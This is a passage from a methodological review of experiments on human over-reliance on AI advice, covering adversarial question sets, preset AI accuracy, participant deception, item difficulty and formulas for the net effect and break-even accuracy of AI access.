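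Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) turn this into a general standard in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. Researchers may call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best choice. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in human judgment, and only ten met the standard in at least one condition. Marcoccia and colleagues met part of the standard by telling paid participants how their answers would be scored, but they apparently didn't tell them how often the AI was right.

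### What the payment results add

The payment results are the best reply to this objection. Payment does not change which answer is more likely to be right, so if unpaid participants had weighed the AI's answer against their own and judged the AI's better, paid participants should have done the same. Paid participants might have said "I don't know" more often, but that would not have increased their number of right answers. Instead, they asked for advice less and got five to seven percentage points more of the questions right. In Studies 3 and 4, payment raised accuracy only among people with AI advice, which suggests that unpaid participants had knowledge or good guesses that they did not bother to use. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their capacity to do so.

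This reply counts against the claim that all of the deference was considered, but much of it may still have been. Even with payment, people with AI scored well below people without it. Their confidence hardly changed (73.5 with payment and 75.9 without), so payment seems to have increased effort without correcting the false belief about the AI. It may also be sensible to put little effort into a short survey that pays 30 pence. The researchers did not record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere, so it is unclear how paid participants found the extra right answers.

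Adversarial items also have a practical justification. Organisations often keep a person in the loop to catch the AI's mistakes, and these items test directly whether the person does. People who accept nearly every wrong answer because the AI is usually right are behaving reasonably, but they provide almost no protection, and it matters little to the organisation whether they had a good excuse for missing a mistake.

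The experiments are good evidence that people often fail to notice when AI advice is wrong, even if they could have done better alone, but they are weaker evidence of a defect in judgment. To show such a defect, researchers would need to tell participants how accurate the AI is on questions like these, or ask them beforehand how accurate they expect it to be, and then see whether they still follow its advice.

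### Choosing a kind of case instead of individual failures

Researchers can also pick a kind of case on which the AI does badly and keep both its right and wrong answers. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used cases unlike those in the AI's training data. They objected that earlier experiments had tested people on cases much like the training data, which overstates the AI's accuracy because real cases often differ.

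They used three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying someone's profession from a short online biography. For the first task, they trained a simple model only on defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to it. The cut-off was 26 in the second task, and in the third the unfamiliar biographies were those shorter than 281 characters. They chose these cut-offs to reduce the AI's accuracy as much as possible. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases drawn at random, and each task had 1,296 participants.

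| Task | AI alone, familiar → unfamiliar | People alone, familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 68.4% → 55.0% | 60.9% → 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% → 56.1% | 60.0% → 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% → 76.6% | 63.5% → 68.4% |

Liu and colleagues expected people to spot the AI's mistakes more easily on unfamiliar cases. In the pretrial task, people agreed with wrong predictions less often on these cases in all six versions of the experiment. In the reoffending task, the difference was significant in three versions. In the biography task, it was not significant in any version that showed AI advice.

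These results are weaker evidence about reliance than they seem, because in three of the six versions participants saw no AI predictions while they judged the cases. In one of those three, they had no AI help at any stage. "Agreement" in these versions means only that the person and the AI made the same mistake separately. The pretrial result appeared even there, so at least part of it comes from people and the AI finding different cases hard. In the reoffending task, only one of the three versions with a significant difference showed participants the AI's prediction.

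Later work also suggests that results from one kind of unfamiliar case may not carry over to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combined human and AI judgments using a formula fitted to some topics, then tested the formula on a topic left out of the fitting. On some topics the formula lost little or no accuracy, and on one group of forecasting questions about prices it did better than a formula fitted to that topic. The paper concludes that the relationship between human and AI judgments can change with the task in ways that are hard to predict.

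### A model's own errors and written errors

Experimenters can collect errors that a model made or write errors themselves. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list 18 studies and how each introduced its errors. In some, the model made its own mistakes, for instance while helping members of the public with medical scenarios. In others, researchers inserted plausible misinformation into the model's responses. One study gave consultants tasks beyond what the AI could do well. Another method is to give the chatbot hidden prompts, as Shaw and Nave did.

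Experimenters have more control when they write the AI's errors themselves. They can give one participant right advice and another wrong advice on the same question, in the same tone and at the same length, so any difference in behaviour comes from the advice. This is not possible with a model's own errors, because the questions it gets wrong may differ in other ways from those it gets right. In the two criminal justice tasks, for example, the cases that were unfamiliar to the AI were also harder for people.

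The drawback is that the experimenter also decides how easy the error is to catch. A model's own errors may contain clues that nobody would think to write. One of the stored answers about Monica's vehicle says that Monica Bellucci plays her, when Paola Cortellesi does. Someone who had seen the film might notice that and distrust the rest of the answer. The three stored answers about the team's uniform each give a different colour. A person who asked twice at home might see the answer change, but participants saw only one stored answer per question.

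Marcoccia and colleagues used errors in the model's own wording, but they chose the questions and kept only answers they judged wrong, so participants saw realistic errors at an unrealistic rate. None of the studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues directly compares natural errors with written ones, so the claim that people catch one kind more easily remains untested. A simple test would be to show one group a natural error and another group a written error on the same question, then compare how often each group accepts the error.

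### Effects, remedies and overall harm

One well-run experiment with adversarial items is enough to show that an effect exists, such as people giving up "I don't know" for an AI's wrong answer, whether or not they asked for it. Such experiments can also narrow down the cause. By changing one thing at a time, Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out technical failures and the act of asking as explanations. They think the effect depends on fluency, not subject matter, and so should appear wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer. This is plausible, but all five experiments used the same six questions, and the researchers say nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right.

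Adversarial items are also useful for testing safeguards, which need to work when the AI is wrong. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues review, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice, but descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

A test with only wrong advice cannot show whether a remedy for overreliance also makes people reject right advice. A warning that made people reject all advice would get a perfect score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A remedy that only made them override more often would probably have lowered their accuracy. Researchers therefore need to test remedies on items with right advice as well.

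Adversarial items cannot show how often harm occurs, because the researchers decided how often the AI would fail. They also cannot show whether access to AI does more harm than good, because they leave out the cases in which it helps. Press coverage tends to obscure how the items were chosen. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says in its text that the researchers deliberately used questions on which AI models typically fail, but the headline does not mention it. The threefold difference in accuracy comes from six film questions and one model, and GPT-5.5's answers would have made people more accurate.

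## Experiments that set how often the AI is wrong

Adversarial items show how people treat wrong advice, but not whether they treat right advice differently. To compare the two, many researchers set the AI's accuracy in advance, often well below what it would achieve in practice. This makes the comparison precise, but participants may not rely on the AI as they would at its ordinary accuracy.

### Why researchers fix the accuracy

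When an AI is accurate, researchers have few errors on which to measure over-reliance. If a participant judges 40 items with an AI that is right on 90% of them, only four items have wrong advice, so that person's over-reliance rate must be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

A comparison between right and wrong advice is most precise with equal numbers of each. If people's answers vary about equally with both kinds, precision depends on the number of items multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy. This product of shares is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%. A researcher would need about 111 items at 90% accuracy to match 40 items at 50%. (Researchers in medical imaging have the same problem with rare diseases.)

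*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) limited the number of planted errors because participants who saw too many might stop trusting the AI. Many experimenters set the AI's accuracy at 70% to 80%, which leaves enough errors to analyse without making the AI look useless.

Researchers who preset the AI's error rate can also assign wrong advice to items at random, whereas a real AI's errors may fall mainly on the hard ones.

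Some researchers simulate an AI instead of training one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people a picture of a meal and asked which ingredient to replace to make it low in carbohydrates without losing the flavour. The simulated AI that advised them recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrate 75% of the time. The researchers used a simulation because they "wanted to have control over the type and prevalence of error" (quoted by the economist Jason Collins in *The AI behind the curtain*, 2026).

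### Seven problems with a tempting wrong answer

In January 2026 Shaw and Nave published three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 participants in total. They used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of 10. Shaw and Nave reworded the problems so that participants would not recognise them.

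Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each problem. A hidden prompt made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation, so about half of its answers were wrong.

Study 1 had 121 people work alone and 238 work with the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table gives the share of problems that people solved, including those on which they did not consult the chatbot.

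| Group | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

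The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without AI got 54.2% of the problems wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done equally badly alone, its wrong advice turned about a quarter of their answers from right to wrong. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they consulted the chatbot, so a more exact figure is not possible.

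Errors that a model makes on its own may do less damage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which its AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 77.0% of them when the AI was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Yet on the items the AI got wrong, they did no worse than people without AI. One likely reason is that these items were hard, so people had little accuracy to lose. Even when people rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

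Study 2 of Shaw and Nave's paper gave some participants a 30-second time limit. Participants without the limit followed 80.3% of right advice and 74.6% of wrong advice. Those with the limit followed 67.4% of right advice and 72.3% of wrong advice, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart. However, the difference in selectivity between the two groups was not statistically significant.

#### Payment and feedback

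In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious of all advice.

Payment and feedback also made people much better at the problems themselves, raising their accuracy without AI from 42.4% to 64.2% (see table). Someone who can solve a problem is well placed to reject a wrong answer to it, whatever they think of the AI, so the apparent remedy for over-reliance may partly reflect better problem-solving.

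Payment and feedback look less helpful when each group is compared with its own accuracy without AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points in the control group and 18.7 in the paid group. As a share of the problems that people would have solved alone, the losses were almost the same, at 28% and 29%. Each participant attempted only one problem without AI, so these estimates are rough and the gap between 11.7 and 18.7 could easily be chance. Still, they do not suggest that payment and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. The study also cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which let people discover how often the chatbot failed.

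#### Was this surrender?

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They add that it is "not inherently irrational", since it can be best to defer to a system that performs better than you do.

Even in their own experiment, someone who copied every answer from the chatbot would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% that people in Study 1 scored alone, and with far less effort. Copying was clearly a bad strategy only for the paid group in Study 3, who scored 64.2% alone.

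Their measure also does not capture whether people scrutinized the chatbot's advice. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted every case in which they followed it as surrender. Across the three studies, people followed the wrong advice in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and got the problem right in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%. Although "surrender" implies something about how people were thinking, this is again the outcome-graded standard, so a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

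The experiments show that people follow a chatbot's wrong answers to short reasoning problems often enough to lower their accuracy. Because Shaw and Nave chose the error rate, the overall effect of chatbot access in their studies does not show what the effect would be elsewhere, although the separate results for right and wrong advice can be reweighted for other error rates.

### Telling participants the wrong accuracy

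Researchers who preset the AI's accuracy must also decide what to tell participants about it. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with advice from a statistical model. The researchers falsely told them that the model was 85% accurate, and chose 15 practice cases on which it did perform that well. Its accuracy on test data was 66.5%.

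For the main part, the researchers chose 36 cases and reversed eight of the model's correct predictions to create errors that participants could plausibly catch. This left 21 of the 36 predictions correct (58.3%). Without the reversals, 29 would have been correct (81%), which is close to the accuracy participants had been told. Most of the gap between stated and actual accuracy in this experiment therefore came from the planted errors.

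Rastogi and colleagues studied anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, which here was the AI's prediction. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

The same experiment suggests that people may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. Participants rejected only about 10% of the other 28 predictions, seven of which were the model's own mistakes. Even if all those rejections were of the seven mistakes, people would have caught only about 40% of them, a smaller share than they caught of the planted errors. But Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, suspects an error in the chart because the 10% figure is so low, so this is weak evidence.

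The second experiment had 479 participants and used the same 85% claim. This time the researchers withheld three useful facts about each student, such as study hours, from the model but not from participants, which weakened the model to about 60% accuracy. On cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, people without AI were right 61.8% of the time, but the groups with AI were right only 36% to 44% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring bias.

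#### The dispute over bias

Collins objects that participants had good reason to trust the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had shown them practice cases that confirmed this. He compares this to hearing from one of his children that a coin is normal and then seeing it land heads twice, which would barely change his belief that the coin is fair. He argues that using credible information is not a bias, even if it leads to a worse decision.

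He also points out that the AI groups did better than people alone when the advice was right. Across all cases, people without AI scored 61.9% and the four AI groups scored between 61.0% and 61.9%. Following the advice therefore barely lowered participants' overall scores, even though the AI was far less accurate than they believed.

The researchers defend the mismatch as realistic. A model's accuracy often drops when its cases differ from those it learned from, and people who go on trusting it then trust it too much. This is a sound reason to run the experiment, since a hospital or a school may well buy a system because of an accuracy figure that does not hold for its own cases, and it is useful to know whether staff would notice. But the defence does not answer Collins, because people who have no way of knowing that accuracy has dropped are misinformed, not biased. It also fits the first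 experiment less well than the second, because in the first the researchers reversed correct predictions by hand.

Collins also noticed that in the second experiment, whenever a change to the procedure made people follow less wrong advice, it made them follow less right advice too. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the way advice was presented changed how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Such a change can look helpful in an experiment where the AI is often wrong, but do harm in a workplace where it is usually right.

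#### Deception and simulated AI

Collins objects more broadly to deceiving participants. Experimental economists do not publish studies that lie to participants, but research on human-AI interaction has no such rule. One reason for the rule is that people who suspect a lie behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, those who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group. People who discover that they have been deceived may also distrust the next experiment, which is a particular problem online, where many participants take part in studies all day.

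Collins raises a similar doubt about simulated AI such as the one used by Buçinca and colleagues. The results apply to real systems only if participants believed that an AI was advising them and the invented advice produced the same behaviour as real advice would. Researchers rarely test either assumption. Collins does not claim that the results are wrong, and he understands why researchers simulate an AI, since it is hard to find a real one that makes the right number and kind of errors.

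Language models have made it much easier to build a working AI for almost any task, but, as Collins concedes, they give researchers less control. Shaw and Nave's hidden prompts are a compromise. Their participants talked to a real chatbot in its own fluent style, while the researchers controlled when it was wrong. However, the chatbot gave bad answers because the researchers had instructed it to, which is not how chatbots normally make mistakes.

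### Does reliance change with the error rate?

If people respond to wrong advice the same way however often it occurs, an over-reliance rate measured with an AI that is 50% accurate should also hold for one that is 95% accurate. If people trust the AI more as its accuracy improves, the measured rate will underestimate over-reliance at 95%.

The most direct evidence comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. One group worked alone, and the others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The two imperfect AIs were real algorithms that software engineers had built for an earlier study.

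Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They also had eight practice rounds with it, with feedback, before the 32 applications that counted.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters followed the better AI much more often. Agreement would rise somewhat even if over-reliance and under-reliance rates were the same in both groups, because a better AI gives people more right answers to agree with, but this effect is small. For example, with an over-reliance rate of 40% and an under-reliance rate of 20%, agreement would be 70% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The actual gap was 21 points.

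However, the figure for the weaker AI is surprisingly low. Two judges who are each right about 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on about 63% of cases by chance. Recruiters who ignored the weaker AI would therefore have agreed with it more often than these recruiters did. Either these recruiters deliberately contradicted it, or the published figure measures something other than plain agreement.

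#### Did the better AI make recruiters worse?

Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions because they stopped paying attention. In his mathematical model, a person can find the right answer with effort, but makes that effort only when the AI's signal leaves them unsure enough. People are unsure less often with a more accurate AI, so they check less and miss a larger share of the mistakes it still makes.

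The evidence on effort is fairly strong. Recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on each application on average. Those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters without AI.

The evidence on accuracy is weak. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5, so it could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua also preregistered a second measure, a 10-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher on this measure, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

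Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that even this result would replicate. He also draws the opposite practical lesson, that recruiters relied on the better AI too little. It would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters brought that down to 74%. He quotes a popular retelling in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's own estimates contradict this, since recruiters with the better AI did slightly better on both measures.

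Collins points out another problem with the design, which is that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other read that the weaker AI had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects the wording mattered more than the numbers. The recruiters' behaviour could therefore reflect the AI's real accuracy, the stated percentage, the adjectives or the practice rounds, and the experiment cannot show which.

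#### Experience and stated figures

Other studies vary the accuracy people experience or the accuracy they hear about, and their results conflict.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 3%, 76% and 97% of the time. It scored trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. No version of a less accurate classifier scored higher than any version of a more accurate one. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found no detectable effect on trust when a system became more or less accurate during the experiment. The two results can be reconciled because the first study compared a nearly useless system with a nearly perfect one and measured behaviour, while the second changed a system's accuracy during use and asked people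 to rate their trust in a questionnaire.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to detect deceptive texts with the help of a model that was 87% accurate, and varied the accuracy they claimed for it. People generally trusted the model less when the claimed accuracy was lower. But they trusted it more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than guessing between two options. This effect almost vanished when Lai and Tan also explained the percentage as a frequency, which suggests that some participants took any accuracy figure as a reason to trust the model.

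According to earlier research summarised in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people report more trust in a system that claims high accuracy, but the claim raises trust less once they have seen the system do worse. People need some way of noticing those errors, and when nobody tells them the right answers, they may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied advisers' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with participants, and found that agreement affected trust even when participants learned the right answer after every trial.

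In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. Without feedback, a participant who thought that the ball cost 10 cents would have taken the chatbot's mistake as confirmation that it was reliable. An AI that was wrong just as often but gave absurd answers would probably have lost people's trust quickly.

#### Complacency and early errors

In the 1990s, before modern AI, engineering psychologists studied a form of excessive trust called complacency, in which people who oversee a reliable automatic system stop checking it. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Mosier and Skitka later used the term "automation bias"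 both for missing a problem that a system fails to flag and for following a system's wrong instruction.

These participants were busy with other tasks, as pilots and plant operators are. In most reliance experiments, people have only one task and know that someone is studying how they do it, so these experiments may understate the complacency that sets in at work.

The order of errors may matter as well as their number. Shaw and Nave cite research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showing that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. If errors are random, the first one comes on average at the second item when the AI is right half the time, and at the twentieth when it is right 95% of the time. A participant given the less accurate AI may have become wary within a minute, while a user of the more accurate one may have had weeks of good advice. Experimenters can randomise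 the order of items so that no single sequence distorts the average, but they cannot recreate a long run of good advice in a short session with many errors.

These studies suggest that people rely more on an AI they have seen be much more accurate, but respond erratically to a stated accuracy percentage. They do not establish how much over-reliance changes between 80% and 95% accuracy, the range that matters for many products. Using an over-reliance rate measured at 50% accuracy to predict behaviour at 95% assumes that the rate stays the same, although if anything it probably rises.

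### Long series and hard items

Two experiments with the same accuracy can still produce different over-reliance rates, because participants may be tired or the items may be hard.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) whether long experiments make people careless. They noted that studies reporting over-reliance had given participants between 20 and 50 tasks in a row. Their participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, with advice from a model. The researchers arranged the biographies in ten blocks of five and included exactly one wrong prediction in each block. This kept the AI's accuracy at 80% throughout and let them track over-reliance from block to block.

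Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last. They also worked faster as they went on. They may have become careless, or they may have come to trust an AI that seemed to be doing well.

To tell these possible causes apart, Zhang and colleagues had other participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If tiredness were the cause, over-reliance should have been lower in this group and should not have risen. Instead, it started higher, then rose among those who saw explanations of the AI's predictions and fell slightly among those who did not. The researchers suspect that the short sessions were not restful, since participants complained about how many there were. With only 47 people in four groups, each point on the graph depends on about a dozen answers,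 which is too few to establish why over-reliance rose.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters also worked faster in the second half of the 32 applications that counted, but the effect of each AI on their accuracy hardly changed. The comparison is only partial, because accuracy is not the same as over-reliance and professionals paid by the hour may stay focused better than volunteers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people always become careless by the end of a long series.

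#### Difficulty

The evidence on difficulty is clearer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, used the same task with 200 participants. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged a biography without AI. If *s* is the share who chose the most popular of the five professions,

difficulty = 1 − (*s* − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly, as they would be if people were guessing. A biography therefore counts as easy even if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer.

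The researchers chose 14 biographies that their model had classified wrongly, with difficulties from 0.10 to 0.66. Each participant saw five of these with the AI's wrong advice, and 14 others with correct advice. The researchers included the correct cases only to give the AI a believable accuracy. Participants saw an accuracy of 73.7%, compared with the model's real accuracy of 89%.

Over-reliance rose steeply with item difficulty. Explanations that highlighted words behind the AI's predictions reduced it on easy biographies but not on hard ones, where they may even have increased it. Zhang and colleagues think that people can use an explanation to check the AI only if they already have a good idea of the answer. Whether a study finds that explanations work would therefore depend on whether it uses only easy or only hard items, even with the same AI, accuracy and kind of participant.

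The researchers' choice of errors also affects the result. They started with 30 of the model's mistakes and dropped the 11 for which the most common answer among 12 volunteers working without AI was the same wrong answer the AI gave. This ensured that agreement with the AI would usually be a sign of its influence, but it also removed the errors people were least likely to catch.

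## How the AI's accuracy changes the apparent harm

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, participants followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, yet access to it raised their overall accuracy. About half of its answers were right, and people gained more from those than they lost from the wrong ones. A more accurate chatbot would have helped them more, and a much less accurate one would have lowered their accuracy.

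### A formula for the net effect

The net effect of AI access combines a change on right-advice items with a change on wrong-advice items. Write *a* for AI accuracy:

Net effect = *a*(*R* − *R*₀) + (1 − *a*)(*W* − *W*₀)

*R* is people's accuracy with AI access on right-advice items, and *R*₀ is their unaided accuracy on the same items. *W* and *W*₀ are the equivalent figures for wrong-advice items. The formula holds for any number of answer options because it uses measured accuracy instead of acceptance rates.

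In Study 1, people solved 45.8% of the problems without AI, 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They therefore gained 25.2 percentage points on right-advice items and lost 14.3 on wrong-advice items:

Net effect = 25.2*a* − 14.3(1 − *a*) = 39.5*a* − 14.3

This is zero when *a* is 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. Above this break-even accuracy, access helps on average. Below it, access does harm.

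| AI accuracy | Net effect (points) | Over-reliance rate | Accepted errors as a share of consulted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −12.3 | 79.8% | 76% |
| 36% | about 0 | 79.8% | 51% |
| 50% | +5.5 | 79.8% | 40% |
| 95% | +23.2 | 79.8% | 4% |

Only the 50% row describes the experiment. The other rows are projections that assume people behave the same way at every accuracy. In every row, people accept four in five of the AI's errors, but at 95% accuracy they would accept an error only once in every 25 uses.

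Real models have covered almost this whole range. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reprints scores that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023 for 150 trick questions of the same type. A version of GPT-3 got 5% right, ChatGPT-3.5 got 59% and ChatGPT-4 got 96%, while people got 38%. If the gains and losses from Study 1 applied, access to the first model would lower people's scores by 12 points, while access to the second and third would raise them by nine and nearly 24. These figures are rough because Shaw and Nave used different questions. Near the bottom of the range, Marcoccia and colleagues measured a loss of 17.6 points among unpaid participants in their Study 2, whose AI was almost always wrong.

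Accuracy also changes which mistakes are worth preventing. With a 95% accurate chatbot, people would solve 69 problems in 100. They would make about 28 of their 31 mistakes on problems where the chatbot had the right answer, mostly because they never asked for it, and about three on problems where it was wrong. Getting people to consult the chatbot more often would therefore raise their accuracy much more than teaching them to catch its errors.

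### Why each kind of item needs its own baseline

Shaw and Nave could use the same unaided accuracy figure for the problems the chatbot got right and those it got wrong because they chose at random which ones it would get wrong. Real systems do not err at random. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI got 68.9% of items right, and a majority vote of people working alone got 49.9% right. On 8.9% of items, the AI was wrong and the majority vote was right. The majority vote was therefore right on about 60% of the items the AI got right, but only 29% of those it got wrong.

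Suppose that people who see this AI's advice score 80% when it is right and 25% when it is wrong (both figures are invented). The table shows the results using a single baseline and using separate ones.

| | Single baseline (49.9%) | Separate baselines (60% and 29%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change on right-advice items | +30 points | +20 points |
| Change on wrong-advice items | −25 points | −4 points |
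| Net effect at 68.9% AI accuracy | +13 points | +13 points |
| Projected net effect at 95% | +27 points | +19 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 45% | 15% |

Using a single baseline gives the correct net effect at the AI accuracy researchers tested, because the two mistakes cancel. But it makes wrong advice look about seven times as harmful as it is, and it gives wrong projections for other AI accuracies.

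Actual results from the same paper illustrate the formula. On the items where the AI had low confidence, its preferred answer was right 37.7% of the time. AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when that answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The formula gives 0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3, or 9.9 points, which matches the measured rise from 28.4% to 38.3%. The 5.3-point gain could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. Perhaps this is because people saw the AI's two most likely answers, so the second could be right when the first was wrong. If wrong advice does no harm, there is no break-even accuracy, and access to the AI helps no matter how often it is wrong.

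*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found a similar gap between over-reliance and the harm it causes in a computer simulation. On hard tasks, simulated users of a poor AI over-relied more than users of a good one (0.280 against 0.119), but their mistakes in relying on it harmed them less (0.167 against 0.441). The paper attributes this to the fact that users of the poor AI would have done badly alone too. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the point but don't prove it.

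Baselines also change when a developer improves the AI. A better model may stop making the mistakes that people could easily have caught, leaving errors on items that people also find hard. Each wrong answer would then reduce users' accuracy less, but they would also be less likely to notice it. Projecting results to a different mix of cases for the same system is therefore safer than projecting them to a new system.

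### When some mistakes cost more

The net effect gives equal weight to a mistake that the AI causes and one that it prevents. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers, argues that over-reliance and under-reliance have unequal consequences. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the patient still gets the existing standard of care, whereas acting on a wrong answer may lead her to give the wrong dose.

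Suppose that a point of accuracy lost on wrong-advice items counts *k* times as much as a point gained on right-advice items. Access then breaks even when

*k* = *a*(*R* − *R*₀) / [(1 − *a*)(*W*₀ − *W*)]

With the Study 1 figures, *k* is 1.8 at 50% AI accuracy and about 33 at 95%. Someone who considers a loss twice as important as a gain would withhold the chatbot at 50% accuracy but provide it at 95%.

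Even where mistakes can kill, a weight of 33 is justified only if the mistakes the AI causes are 33 times as bad as the ones it prevents. A wrong dose is just as dangerous when the health worker thought of it herself, and correct advice would have prevented some of her errors.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest penalising accepted errors with the F-score, which computer scientists use to grade classifiers. It combines the share of accepted advice that was right with the share of right advice that the person accepted, and researchers can give more weight to either share. But the F-score also depends on AI accuracy. With F0.5, which penalises accepted errors more, someone who accepts everything scores 74% with a 70% accurate AI and 96% with a 95% accurate one. The weighting is also a convention, whereas researchers can base *k* on the actual consequences of mistakes.

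### If behaviour changes with accuracy

The projections assume that people would treat advice the same way however accurate the AI was. They probably would not, since people tend to rely more on an AI they have seen do well.

Suppose that users of a 95% accurate chatbot trusted it so much that they solved only 10% of the problems it got wrong, instead of 31.5%. Their overall accuracy would fall by only about one point, from 69% to 68%, because the chatbot would give wrong advice on only 5% of problems. But the loss on each wrong-advice item would rise from 14 points to 36, and the break-even weight, *k*, would drop from 33 to 13.

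When the AI is very accurate, the assumption is therefore fairly harmless for estimating average accuracy. It is much riskier for estimating how well people would catch a rare, dangerous error. An organisation that relies on staff to catch such errors needs to measure their behaviour with an AI that errs about as rarely as the real one.

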